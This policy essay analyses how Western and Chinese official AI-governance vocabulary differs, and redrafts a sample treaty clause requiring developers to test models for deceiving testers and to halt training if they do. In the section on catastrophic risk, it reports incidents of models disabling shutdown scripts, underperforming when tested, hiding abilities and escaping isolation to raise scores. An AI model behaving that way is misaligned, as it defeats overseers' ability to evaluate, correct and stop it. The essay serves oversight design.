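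China and the United States co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024. The American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), defines such systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and respectful of human rights. It also asks states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI that cannot comply with human rights law. This is the strongest restriction in either resolution, and it does not rely on the word "human-centric".

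China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), copies most of the American definition, including the words on human rights, but drops "privacy preserving" and adds "artificial intelligence for good for all". "People-centred" was already in UN use, in the phrase "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society", which comes from a 2003 summit. All of these words are in the preamble. The numbered paragraphs are about helping poorer countries with infrastructure, training and finance, and their strongest verb for asking governments to act is "calls upon".

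More than 140 countries co-sponsored the UN resolution on AI capacity-building, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The Chinese press overstated the importance of the preamble. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) reported that the resolution "emphasizes" the principle of being human-centered, but in the UN text "human-centric" is one adjective in a list.

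### Four cases

A phrase that everyone can agree to may still exclude something. The table lists what each phrase most likely excludes, based on how Chinese officials use it.

| Would the phrase rule out... | 以人为本 | 以人民为中心 | 智能向善 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mass surveillance? | Unclear | No | No |
| political censorship of chatbots? | No | No | No, and it may favor it |
| an unsafe but useful model? | Perhaps, if lives are at risk | Unclear | Unclear |
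| export controls? | No | No | Yes, in Beijing's view |

The State Council's plan tests the first case, because it combines people-centered thinking with a call to use AI for "public security early warning". *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), a later guide for officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, similarly endorses "a people-centered approach" and suggests using drones and video cameras to monitor roads, bridges and gas pipes. Most of this is maintenance, but the software should also identify "anomalous behavior", and another item proposes AI that helps law enforcement find clues. If the people's interest includes order, and the Party decides what order requires, then surveillance can serve the people. 以人为本 offers slightly more support for an objection, since the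 2021 code also protects privacy.

Censorship is a clearer example. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and block content that incites subversion. A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, added further requirements when it took effect in November 2025. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that such standards reflect the leadership's worry about output the Party considers objectionable, though it is unclear how closely companies will follow them. An official who thinks a chatbot's account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings would harm society can defend blocking it as "AI for good", so a Western drafter who uses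 the phrase to mean "no censorship" will not be understood.

The third case is a hypothetical free medical model that helps village clinics with no doctor but also gives good advice on making a nerve agent. Respect for life is a reason both to release the model and to withhold it. "AI for good" also supports both choices, because release would help poor patients but might also help terrorists, and the phrase provides no rule for choosing between the two.

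State media have lately leaned towards open release. People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026) discusses an American commentary that contrasted treating advanced AI like nuclear weapons, under strict control, with treating it like nuclear energy, with openness and sharing. The article presents a choice between AI as a tool for monopoly and AI as a public good, and says it should be people-centered and benefit all. On this view, a proposal to restrict dangerous models could look like an attempt at monopoly. The nuclear energy comparison gives a drafter a good reply, because countries share reactor technology under international inspection.

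Export controls are the only one of the four that Beijing would confidently say "AI for good" forbids. Paragraph 6 of China's resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) put similar words in its opening sentence. Washington co-sponsored the resolution, then tightened its chip controls again in December 2024. American lawyers could point out that the paragraph covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and that the resolution excludes military AI. Even in this case, Beijing's objection rests on paragraph 6, and the phrase "for good for all" adds only rhetorical appeal.

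### The charge that the state comes first

Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that China's approach to AI centers on the state. She finds that its international proposals stress sovereignty and cooperation between governments, and that they mention privacy but omit access to information and freedom of expression. She also cites a report that China uses language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance of its ethnic minorities.

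Her most striking example comes from Uganda, where developers adapted an Alibaba model into a chatbot for local languages. The China Media Project found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. This is only one chatbot, and the softer criticism could have several causes, but it suggests that censoring a model on some subjects can make its answers more cautious on subjects the censors didn't list.

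Wang also faults Beijing for not signing the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. This is weaker evidence, because China is not a member of the Council and did not help negotiate the convention.

The best Chinese reply starts with people who have no AI at all. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, introduced the 2024 resolution by saying that most people, especially in developing countries, had yet to gain real access to AI or benefit from it. A right to criticize the government through a chatbot means little to someone who cannot afford to use one. Chinese companies have made capable models cheap and let anyone download them. Wang herself says low cost is part of their appeal, and cites a report that Chinese models accounted for more than half of global use in February 2026. The United States restricts the chips that poorer countries would need to build their own models.

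Many governments find this persuasive. The German broadcaster DW reported that 12 Asian and 10 African countries were among those that signed up to a China-backed intergovernmental body on AI in July 2026. Bandurski and colleagues are highly critical of Beijing, but they also think its message on development succeeds because it addresses real grievances about global inequality and Western hypocrisy.

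The reply is strong on who should benefit from AI, a question Western proposals often neglect. But it does not answer Wang's complaint that the people affected have no way to object. A farmer can gain from a crop-disease app and still have no remedy when the police use another system to watch her village. If the state alone judges what is good for people, the term "people-centered" cannot settle a dispute between a person and the state.

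### Preamble or obligation?

"People-centered" and "AI for good" belong in a preamble. The two governments have used them there or in similar opening statements, and neither phrase is specific enough to guide an engineer or an official. When Xi turned to action in Shanghai, he used other terms, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, according to DW.

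The EU's AI Act separates its general aims from its specific prohibitions. Article 1 names "human-centric" AI as one of the aims, while Article 5 bans social scoring and describes the forbidden practice in detail, so a court can apply the ban without deciding whether a scoring system is human-centric. TC260's guidelines have a similar structure but no legal force. Their usable parts are the right to opt out and the arrangements for emergency intervention.

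"For all" is a partial exception, because a drafter can turn it into a numerical target. For example, two governments could promise to train 500 regulators from developing countries by 2028, and anyone could count them. Unlike the phrase alone, such a promise would also give Beijing some of what it means by "AI for good".

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a preamble is part of the context for interpreting the rest of the treaty. If a treaty opened with "AI for good for all" and later restricted the release of dangerous models, a government that wanted to release one could cite the preamble in its defense. The clause on dangerous models should state that it applies even when a model would also do a great deal of good.

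## Redrafting a proposal: a worked example

After the preamble, a proposal has to specify who must do what. In AI risk proposals, this part usually contains the Western technical terms, such as "deceptive alignment" and "existential-risk threshold". Official Chinese texts now describe many of the same dangers, so a drafter can take some of the wording for this part from them too.

### How far official texts cover catastrophic risk

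In July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, warned the Security Council of AI becoming a "runaway wild horse" and said that humans must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI quotes him. He also wanted stronger testing throughout a system's life, but did not suggest when to press the stop button.

In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 went into more detail in version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. In the passages that Tsinghua CISS quotes, the committee says that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, and compete with humans for control. It wants strict prevention of any loss of control that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the framework as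 a comprehensive statement of the views of Chinese technical experts and policy advisers, which are not quite the same as the leadership's.

Version 3.0, released in September 2026, is less speculative. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help improve themselves, and that its speed and direction might escape human control. The committee lists models that actively deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It also cites industry reports of three kinds of incident. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and did worse on purpose. Others broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their scores.

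In his Shanghai speech two months earlier, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Version 3.0 repeats one of his sentences almost in full, from laws and technical monitoring to keeping AI always under human control. It also borrows his phrase "questions of the times" (时代之问). This wording moved so quickly from the top leader into a technical document that a drafter can be fairly confident it is settled.

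These texts reduce the need to avoid Western terms, but more for some terms than for others. The proposal can keep "loss of control" if it defines the term. "Catastrophic risk" (灾难性风险) is also safe, because version 3.0 calls for work on shared norms to deal with it. "Alignment" (对齐) appears there too, as a technical term. Of these terms, only "existential risk" is still worth replacing. Andrew Yao, who helps to lead China's AI safety institute, has used it in public, but TC260 prefers the longer phrase about survival and development.

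The authority behind all this is easy to overestimate. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory but regulators may follow it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the Cyberspace Administration keeps its influence through the committee's annual updates, so the text carries more weight than an ordinary standards paper. But according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* describes a government that had opened AI safety for discussion by early 2026 but had not settled on a position.

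Chinese negotiators may not know the technical texts either. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes an analyst who says the diplomats Beijing sent to the talks under Biden often lacked technical expertise. To them, 安全对齐 ("safety alignment") may be as obscure as "alignment" is to many American diplomats. Version 3.0 is useful mainly because a drafter can describe a danger in ordinary words and then point to a Chinese document that describes it too.

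### Six Western terms and their nearest official phrases

The table pairs six common terms with phrases from Chinese official or state-affiliated sources. The phrase for model evaluation comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), a research institute under the industry ministry.

| Western term | Nearest attested phrase | Source | What the change loses |
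|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 安全对齐, "safety alignment" | TC260, version 3.0 | The authority of a leader's own words |
| Existential risk | 威胁人类生存发展的失控风险, "loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity's survival and development" | TC260, version 2.0 | Other threats to survival, such as an engineered pandemic |
| Loss of control | 防范失控, "forestall loss of control" | Xi, July 2026 | Any statement of which events count |
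| Model evaluation | 安全检测评估, "safety testing and evaluation" | CAICT, January 2026 | What the test looks for |
| Incident reporting | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Foreign Ministry, September 2026 | A duty to use the channel |
| Pause | "press the stop button at critical moments" | Zhang Jun, July 2023 | Stopping before there is an emergency |

The first pair is the closest in meaning. Version 3.0 blames insufficient 安全对齐 during training when models fail to absorb safety rules, and a Western researcher could have written the same. Xi's speech would be a more senior source, but its line "We must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values" comes from a passage on protecting the diversity of cultures. So Xi was probably thinking more about what AI systems tell people than about whether a model secretly pursues its own goals. The official English version contains the word "alignment",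 but it refers to governments coordinating their AI strategies, and the Chinese word there is 对接, not 对齐.

"Safety testing and evaluation" could mean almost any test. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center of the Cyberspace Administration, said China still needs routine tests for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components, and weak model guardrails. His remarks are from a state television report, carried by 央广网 as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A laboratory could run all three kinds of test without checking whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

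"Pause" is the hardest term to replace. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came close to the idea at Davos in January 2025, when he compared AI to driving on a highway. In AI Safety in China's translation, he said that a driver whose brakes are not under control cannot step on the accelerator with confidence. He was arguing that good brakes let a country go faster. TC260 has also written about "system intervention mechanisms" for AI agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, and version 3.0 mentions "interruptibility" (可中断性). Both phrases refer to interrupting a running system. Pausing training is different because a company would have to give up progress on a product that has not yet hurt anyone.

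### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists use "AI safety" mostly for harm that a system causes through accident, misuse or bad goals, and "AI security" mostly for protecting systems and countries from attackers. Chinese readers infer the difference from context. The word appears twice on the cover of version 3.0. The official English translates it as "safety" in the title, "AI Safety Governance Framework", and as "security" in the committee's name, which includes "Cybersecurity". CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security" in the framework's title instead. AI Safety in China has used "safe/secure" to avoid choosing.

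The official translators of Xi's speech did not settle on one word either:

- 安全可控 became "secure and controllable".
- 安全、可靠、可控 became "safe, secure and controllable". The word in the middle, 可靠, normally means "reliable".
- 发展和安全并重, literally "equal weight to development and 安全", became a sentence about "safety and security in AI development".
- 安全底线, the "bottom line" of 安全, became "the line of security".

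The second example matters to anyone who wants to use "reliable" to express part of the meaning of alignment. An official translator may leave the word out of the English text, and nobody comparing the two versions quickly would notice.

An American who proposes cooperation on "AI safety" can therefore get an agreement on 人工智能安全 that covers much more. Version 3.0 lists supply chains among the 安全 risks of AI and says, without naming the United States, that certain countries use technological monopoly and export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services. A clause that committed both governments to "address the AI safety risks in Framework 3.0" would cover American chip controls as well as models that refuse to shut down. Xi made a similar connection in Shanghai, where he called for keeping AI under human control and, in the next sentence, asked countries to oppose overstretching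 "national security" and putting one country's 安全 above another's.

A clause should name the harm, because a better translation of 安全 will not change the word in the Chinese text. If the clause cites version 3.0, it should cite the passage on models that deceive evaluators rather than the whole document.

### How much damage counts as catastrophic

The sample clause below also needs a threshold. The most precise definitions available come from the two Track II glossaries, and only the American one has numbers. By the Brookings definition, a catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do at least one of two things:

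- permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population;
- make at least 50% of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable at once, though not necessarily for good.

An existential risk uses the same percentages for the whole world.

The thresholds produce odd results. Twenty percent of the population is about 280 million people in China and 80,000 in Iceland, so an AI-designed disease that permanently injured 80,000 Icelanders would meet the first test, but one that did the same to 100 million Chinese people would not. The second test can be very easy to meet, because the damage need not last. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity for much of a day. Half of each country's infrastructure was arguably unusable during the blackout, though few people would consider it a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic. "Existential" is also used more loosely here than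 in most Western writing, since humanity would survive an event that harmed a fifth of its members.

Tsinghua CISS's entry on loss of control has no comparable number for where the danger becomes catastrophic. It includes a simple chart on which risk is low under "absolute control" and high under "loss of control". The closest verbal test is in version 2.0, a threat to humanity's survival and development, and readers have to judge what meets it.

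In version 3.0, TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The Brookings numbers measure the damage an event would do, whereas TC260's criteria describe the system before any event. TC260's approach is closer to what a drafter needs for a clause about testing, because an engineer halfway through a training run can measure what a model does in a test but not whether it will harm 20% of a population.

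### The sample clause

The clause to redraft is an invented illustration, though real proposals contain many like it:

> Developers shall test frontier models for deceptive alignment and shall pause training if an existential-risk threshold is passed.

"Deceptive alignment" means that a model has different goals from its developers but behaves as they want while it thinks they are watching. AI companies use the term, including Google DeepMind (2025) in the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

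The first step is to state the required action without jargon. "Deceptive alignment" describes a motive, which testers cannot observe directly. They can observe behavior, for example by giving a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the results. "Frontier models" can become "every new model more capable than those the developer has already released". The "existential-risk threshold" should be removed, because nobody has defined one that an engineer could apply. In plain words, the request is to check whether the model tricks the people testing it and, if it does, to stop training it.

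The next step is to find attested phrases. Version 3.0 has three that fit almost exactly: actively deceiving evaluators (主动欺骗评测人员), hiding real abilities (隐藏真实能力), and refusing to stop after a shutdown instruction. Xi's speech gives the purpose, which is to forestall loss of control and keep AI always under human control. The search also turns up many phrases that sound suitable but describe no action.

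### A version that obliges nobody

A drafter who stopped there and built the clause only from official phrases might write this:

> The two sides will take a people-centered approach and develop AI for good. They will strengthen risk awareness, improve safety testing and evaluation, build early warning and emergency response systems, hold the bottom line of security and prevent loss of control, so that AI is always safe, reliable, controllable and under human control.

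Both governments could probably sign this, but it would not oblige anyone to do anything specific. Suppose a company trains a model that lies to its testers, then skips the tests and sells it. The company has not broken the clause, which addresses "the two sides". The governments have not clearly broken it either, since each could point to a conference on risk awareness and a new set of guidelines. The strictest words are "always" and "under human control", but the two countries have no agreed definition of human control by which to judge the company. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that legal requirements for human oversight can write vague or inconsistent ideas of "oversight" and "control" into the rules, and could undermine the evaluation of the systems they are meant to govern.

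The failed version is also worse than no clause in one respect, because if somebody later proposed a real test for deception, either government could reply that the existing text already covers it.

### A version that keeps the obligation

To keep the obligation, the drafter has to add who tests, what result triggers action and what follows. Chinese practice already offers an answer to the first. In the state television report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of assessment: the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators make spot checks. He is worth quoting to a Chinese counterpart because his academy helped to write version 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). With his first two layers, the clause could read:

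> To forestall loss of control and keep AI always under human control, each government will require the developers listed in the annex to test every new model that is more capable than those they have released. They will test it at least every three months during training and again before release. The tests will check whether the model deceives its testers, hides what it can do, or prevents people from shutting it down. The developer will run at least 3,000 trials, and an independent tester named by its government will repeat them. If either confirms even one case of this behavior, the developer will stop training the model within 24 hours. The developer may resume only when it has corrected the cause and the independent tester has repeated all the trials without finding another case.

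A short calculation gives the number of trials. Suppose a model deceives its testers once in every 1,000 trials on average, and the trials are independent. The chance that 1,000 trials all show no deception is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 3,000 trials, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5%.

The other numbers are placeholders. A single confirmed case may be too strict a trigger, since version 3.0 reports this kind of behavior in existing models. Experts might prefer a rate, such as five in 3,000, and they could change the number in an annex without reopening the clause.

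| | Original clause | Official phrases only | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Developers | "The two sides" | Listed developers and an independent tester |
| What they do | Test for a hidden motive | "Improve" testing | Run 3,000 trials for three named behaviors |
| What triggers action | An undefined threshold | Nothing | One confirmed case |
| What follows | A pause, with no rule for ending it | Nothing | Training stops until repeat tests are clean |

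The original clause scores only a little better than the failed one on the third question. Its Western vocabulary made it sound more exact than it was, so redrafting it for Beijing exposed a gap that an American company's lawyers could have exploited.

The final version loses the phrase "deceptive alignment", which at least reminds the reader that a model could recognize every trial as a test, pass all 3,000, and still have goals its developers would reject. Version 3.0 acknowledges that such behavior challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluation. A drafter could add a sentence requiring testers to disguise the trials as ordinary work, though nobody can guarantee that the disguise will fool a capable model.

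### Checking the clause by back-translation

Translating the redrafted proposal back into English shows whether it still contains the obligation. Most differences this produces are harmless. For example, the official title of Xi's speech begins "Joining Hands", while Sinocism's translation is called *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026).

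Some differences between the English and Chinese texts change what developers are obliged to do. In the English text of version 2.0 that Tsinghua CISS prints, developers "will be required to conduct regular testing" for loss of control. The Chinese text has 开发者定期进行测试, "developers regularly conduct tests", with no word for "required". An American relying on the English could believe that TC260 had already accepted a duty to test, when the Chinese sentence could be a recommendation or a description of good practice.

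The final version of the sample clause has the same kind of weak points. The table gives a plausible first translation of three expressions from the clause and shows how a second translator might interpret each.

| English clause | First Chinese version | Back in English | Better Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| "test every new model" | 对每个新模型进行安全检测评估 | "carry out security testing and evaluation of every new model" | 检验每个新模型是否欺骗评测人员 ("check whether every new model deceives its evaluators") |
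| "If either confirms one case" | 如任何一方确认一例 | "If either side confirms one case" | 如该开发者或独立评测机构确认一例 ("If the developer or the independent evaluation body confirms one case") |
| "will stop training the model" | 将停止训练该模型 | "will end training of the model" | 必须暂停训练该模型 ("must suspend training of the model") |

The first row brings back the problem with 安全, because a company could satisfy "security testing" by checking for hackers.

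The second row contains the most serious mistake. In a text between two governments, 一方 normally means one of the two governments. The Chinese version would therefore let Washington stop a Chinese company's training run by announcing that it had confirmed a case, and would give Beijing the same power over American companies. Neither government would accept that, and each might suspect the other of slipping it in. The mistake comes partly from the English, where "either" is also vague, so the drafter should name the developer and the tester in both languages.

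In the third row, 停止 could mean ending training permanently, while 暂停 means pausing it. 将 marks the future, like "will", and can sound like a forecast. Chinese laws usually express a duty with 应当, but translators sometimes render it as "should". 必须 ("must") is harder to misread.

It is also harder to sign. If one government objects to 必须暂停, the easiest compromise is to write that developers will "strengthen testing and forestall loss of control", which brings back the failed version. A better compromise would be to ask for a smaller act in equally plain words, such as requiring the developer to report the result to its own government before it continues training. That would no longer stop training automatically, but a regulator could still tell whether the developer had reported.

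## Does familiar wording make agreement more likely?

Redrafting the sample clause exposed a gap in it, which is useful to any reader. But people who advise using Chinese official phrases expect something more, that Beijing will agree more often. That expectation rests on three claims:

- **Wording can cause refusal.** Chinese officials turn down some proposals partly because the terms are foreign, and not only because of what the proposals ask.
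- **Approved phrases make assent cheaper.** An official risks less by accepting "human control" than by accepting "alignment".
- **The benefit survives a rival author.** The phrase still helps when officials know that an American wrote the text.

The argument holds only if all three claims are true. If the claim about rival authors is false, for example, official phrases might help a Chinese professor's proposal but not one from a Washington think tank. Researchers have tested parts of the argument, but mostly on topics other than AI and with participants who are not officials.

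### Fitting a foreign idea to local ones

Political scientists have studied a similar question about norms, which are shared expectations of how states should behave. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Amitav Acharya asks why some foreign norms take hold in a region while others fail. His answer is "localization", in which local people rework a foreign idea until it fits their existing beliefs and practices. He takes the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, who describe rulers seeking out Indian ideas that raised their own authority and cutting the parts that didn't suit institutions they wanted to keep.

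Outsiders can start this process in two ways. They can frame a norm by presenting it in language that makes it look local, as a Western drafter does by writing "forestall loss of control". They can also graft it onto an older rule of the same kind, as campaigners against chemical weapons did with the norm against poison. A Western drafter who attaches a test for deception to TC260's framework is grafting. Acharya thinks local people matter more than outsiders in the rest of the process.

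He compares two proposals to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One came from the European idea of "common security", which its supporters in Asia renamed "cooperative security". ASEAN's members responded by holding formal security dialogues among themselves and taking a central role in a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. The other drew on Western ideas of humanitarian intervention and help for democracy. Its regional names were "constructive intervention" and "flexible engagement", and it produced only weak policy instruments.

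Supporters reworded both cooperative security and flexible engagement for Southeast Asia, but only cooperative security succeeded, so rewording alone cannot explain the outcome. The important difference was that flexible engagement would have weakened ASEAN's rule against interfering in members' internal affairs, while cooperative security left that rule unchanged. The same difference could affect AI proposals. Chinese regulators would gain authority from running their own test for deception but lose it if foreign inspectors worked in a Chinese laboratory, however the proposal was worded.

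Governments can also adopt a norm's wording without accepting the norm. David Capie studied how Southeast Asia received the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that states must protect their people from mass atrocities. Some governments there have used the related phrase "sovereignty as responsibility", but he sees few signs that anyone in the region is driving the doctrine's adoption.

This research makes it plausible that a poor fit can cause a proposal to fail, but fit includes much more than vocabulary. Western terms also do not always prevent agreement on joint AI texts. China's government accepted "alignment" in the Bletchley Declaration, and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects similar statements, including one in which Chinese and Western scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".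 However, such a collection contains only texts that people agreed on, and drafts in which officials crossed out words are not published.

The clearest recent case of a government avoiding a term is in Washington. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) observe that the second Trump administration stopped using the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues still expected much of the policy to continue, including work on global standards and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing. So a word can become unusable inside a government while some of the policy behind it survives, which is what the advice about wording assumes of Beijing. A drafter must also satisfy both governments, and in early 2025 "AI safety" was probably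 less acceptable in Washington than in Beijing.

### What an approved phrase saves an official

The way Chinese institutions handle set phrases is a good reason to think that approved wording makes agreement easier. Direct proof would have to come from inside a ministry, such as records of how quickly officials cleared two drafts that differed only in wording. Without such records, the nearest evidence comes from surveys of Chinese citizens.

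In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) asked Chinese respondents about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. The answers suggest that leaders could reduce public opposition to backing down by invoking China's peaceful identity, among other methods. A familiar description of the nation might therefore make a concession easier to defend at home. But in this scenario the words would come from a Chinese leader, not a foreign drafter.

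*Framing Foreign Aid*, a working paper on Chinese public opinion, is less encouraging. It identifies three main ways People's Daily presented foreign aid between 2015 and 2021: as an economic benefit, a political gain or a humanitarian duty. In an experiment with 2,959 Chinese respondents, official framing made no difference on average to support for aid, although support was already high and had little room to rise.

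Both experiments measure persuasion, but an official may not need persuading. Someone in the Foreign Ministry who already favors a proposal might only need wording that no superior will question. A phrase could therefore help a document get through a ministry even if it doesn't persuade the public.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* is a participants' account of Track II talks between Brookings and CISS teams, published shortly before the two governments first met on AI in 2024. The teams had been talking for five years and had agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed that weapons using AI should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The Pentagon's directive uses "appropriate" and Chinese position papers use "human control", so the phrase let each team keep its own side's term.

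Shared definitions do not seem to have produced these agreements. At their ninth meeting, in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms of their glossary, among them "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". The six did not include "human control" or any nuclear term. The teams compared official definitions of these terms without merging them.

The participants credit the dialogue with narrowing differences and dispelling myths about each side. But they are describing their own work, and five years of meetings in neutral countries could have built that understanding without any glossary. Their experience is stronger evidence that explaining terms helps than that borrowing them does.

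### When the reader knows who wrote the text

Even if a drafter rewords an entire proposal, it may still have an American name on the cover. Psychologists studying reactive devaluation, the discounting of an adversary's proposals, have tested how much the name matters. In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, Ross (1995) discusses an early experiment he ran with Constance Stillinger and other colleagues.

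Researchers asked Americans on the street about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and later give up all nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed it. Everyone heard the same terms, but the researchers varied whom they named as the plan's author.

| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan even-handed or good for the United States |
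|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| A group of strategy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

The proposal did almost as well when attributed to unnamed analysts as when attributed to Reagan. This suggests that a neutral author, such as a UN body or a joint group of scientists, might help an AI proposal more than a change of vocabulary would.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, studied a situation closer to the drafter's. They showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Participants rated it lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to Israel's government, even though the wording came from the participants' own side. The researchers did not test whether a plan in Palestinian wording would have been rated lower still, so familiar wording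 may have reduced the effect.

The reader's politics also mattered. Jewish hawks thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, but Jewish doves did not. A further experiment examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who offers it. That would be a problem for a drafter, because "human control" may sound like a principle when Xi says it and like a limit on Chinese weapons when an American does.

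Some of this suspicion is reasonable, because a reader who cannot judge a technical clause can learn something from the fact that a rival wants it. Explaining what each side would give up under a clause may therefore reassure an official more than a familiar phrase would.

In the experiments reported in *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution* (2022), 307 Jewish Israelis read a proposal for security cooperation with the Palestinians. Some read it in Hebrew, their native language, and others in English. The researchers attributed the proposal to either an Israeli or a Palestinian delegation. Participants rated how fair and favorable it was to Israel, and how much they agreed with it, from 1 to 9.

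| Supposed author | Average rating in Hebrew | Average rating in English |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli delegation | 6.32 | 5.19 |
| Palestinian delegation | 5.57 | 4.55 |

Attributing the proposal to the rival lowered its rating by about 0.7 points overall, and writing it in English rather than Hebrew lowered it by about 1.1. Hebrew raised the rating of the Palestinian delegation's proposal almost as much as that of the Israeli delegation's, and the Palestinian proposal in Hebrew scored higher than the Israeli proposal in English. This is the best available evidence that the form of a text can make it better received when a rival is the author.

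The benefit was smaller in two later experiments that used only the Palestinian delegation, at 0.49 points among 411 people and 0.65 among 404. In the last experiment, participants also reported less hatred and more sympathy after reading the Hebrew version. But Hebrew did not improve their opinion of the delegation in either experiment. In the experiment that asked about motives, people who read the Hebrew text rated the Palestinians as acting more in their own interest (6.46 points) than people who read the English text did (5.87). Readers may therefore like a text more in familiar language but trust its author's motives less.

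These results concern a native language, not official phrases, and the participants were more secular, educated and left-wing than Israeli Jews in general. The results still support giving Chinese readers a carefully written Chinese text from the start instead of leaving them to work from the English. A drafter can get that benefit with ordinary Chinese words.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the advice, which would give Chinese readers the same AI proposal in either Western or official wording, attributed to either an American or a Chinese institute. The Hebrew researchers calculated that they needed 193 people per version for a good chance of detecting an effect like the one they had already seen, so four versions would take about 770 people. Finding out whether official wording helps the American institute less than the Chinese one would probably take many more. Even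 a large enough experiment would measure readers' opinions rather than what a ministry would approve.

### What shared words in documents can show

In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents from governments, companies and legal scholars, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Bilingual researchers read each document line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of the authors then independently graded how far the American and Chinese passages agreed, and settled differences by discussion.

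| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; poor explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

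The study is a good guide to subjects that both sides would find familiar. It cannot show that shared wording causes agreement, because the researchers did not compare proposals that governments accepted with ones they refused. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country speaks to its own audience.

The two countries may also use the same words for reasons unrelated to diplomacy. Chinese companies read American research, and Tencent's white paper on AI safety refers to American companies' model evaluations. Engineers in both countries test similar systems and face similar failures, which would produce shared terms even if the two governments never spoke.

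Sometimes two governments use the same word for different things. The Chinese and US governments both wanted developers to evaluate their models, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that the tests covered different things. A benchmark from the Chinese institute CAICT put hazardous chemicals under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than the internet alone does. A joint call for "evaluations" would have satisfied both governments without requiring either to test for what concerned the other.

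The sample was also uneven. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones. An overlap between that order and a Chinese company's white paper is weak evidence of what two ministries would sign today.

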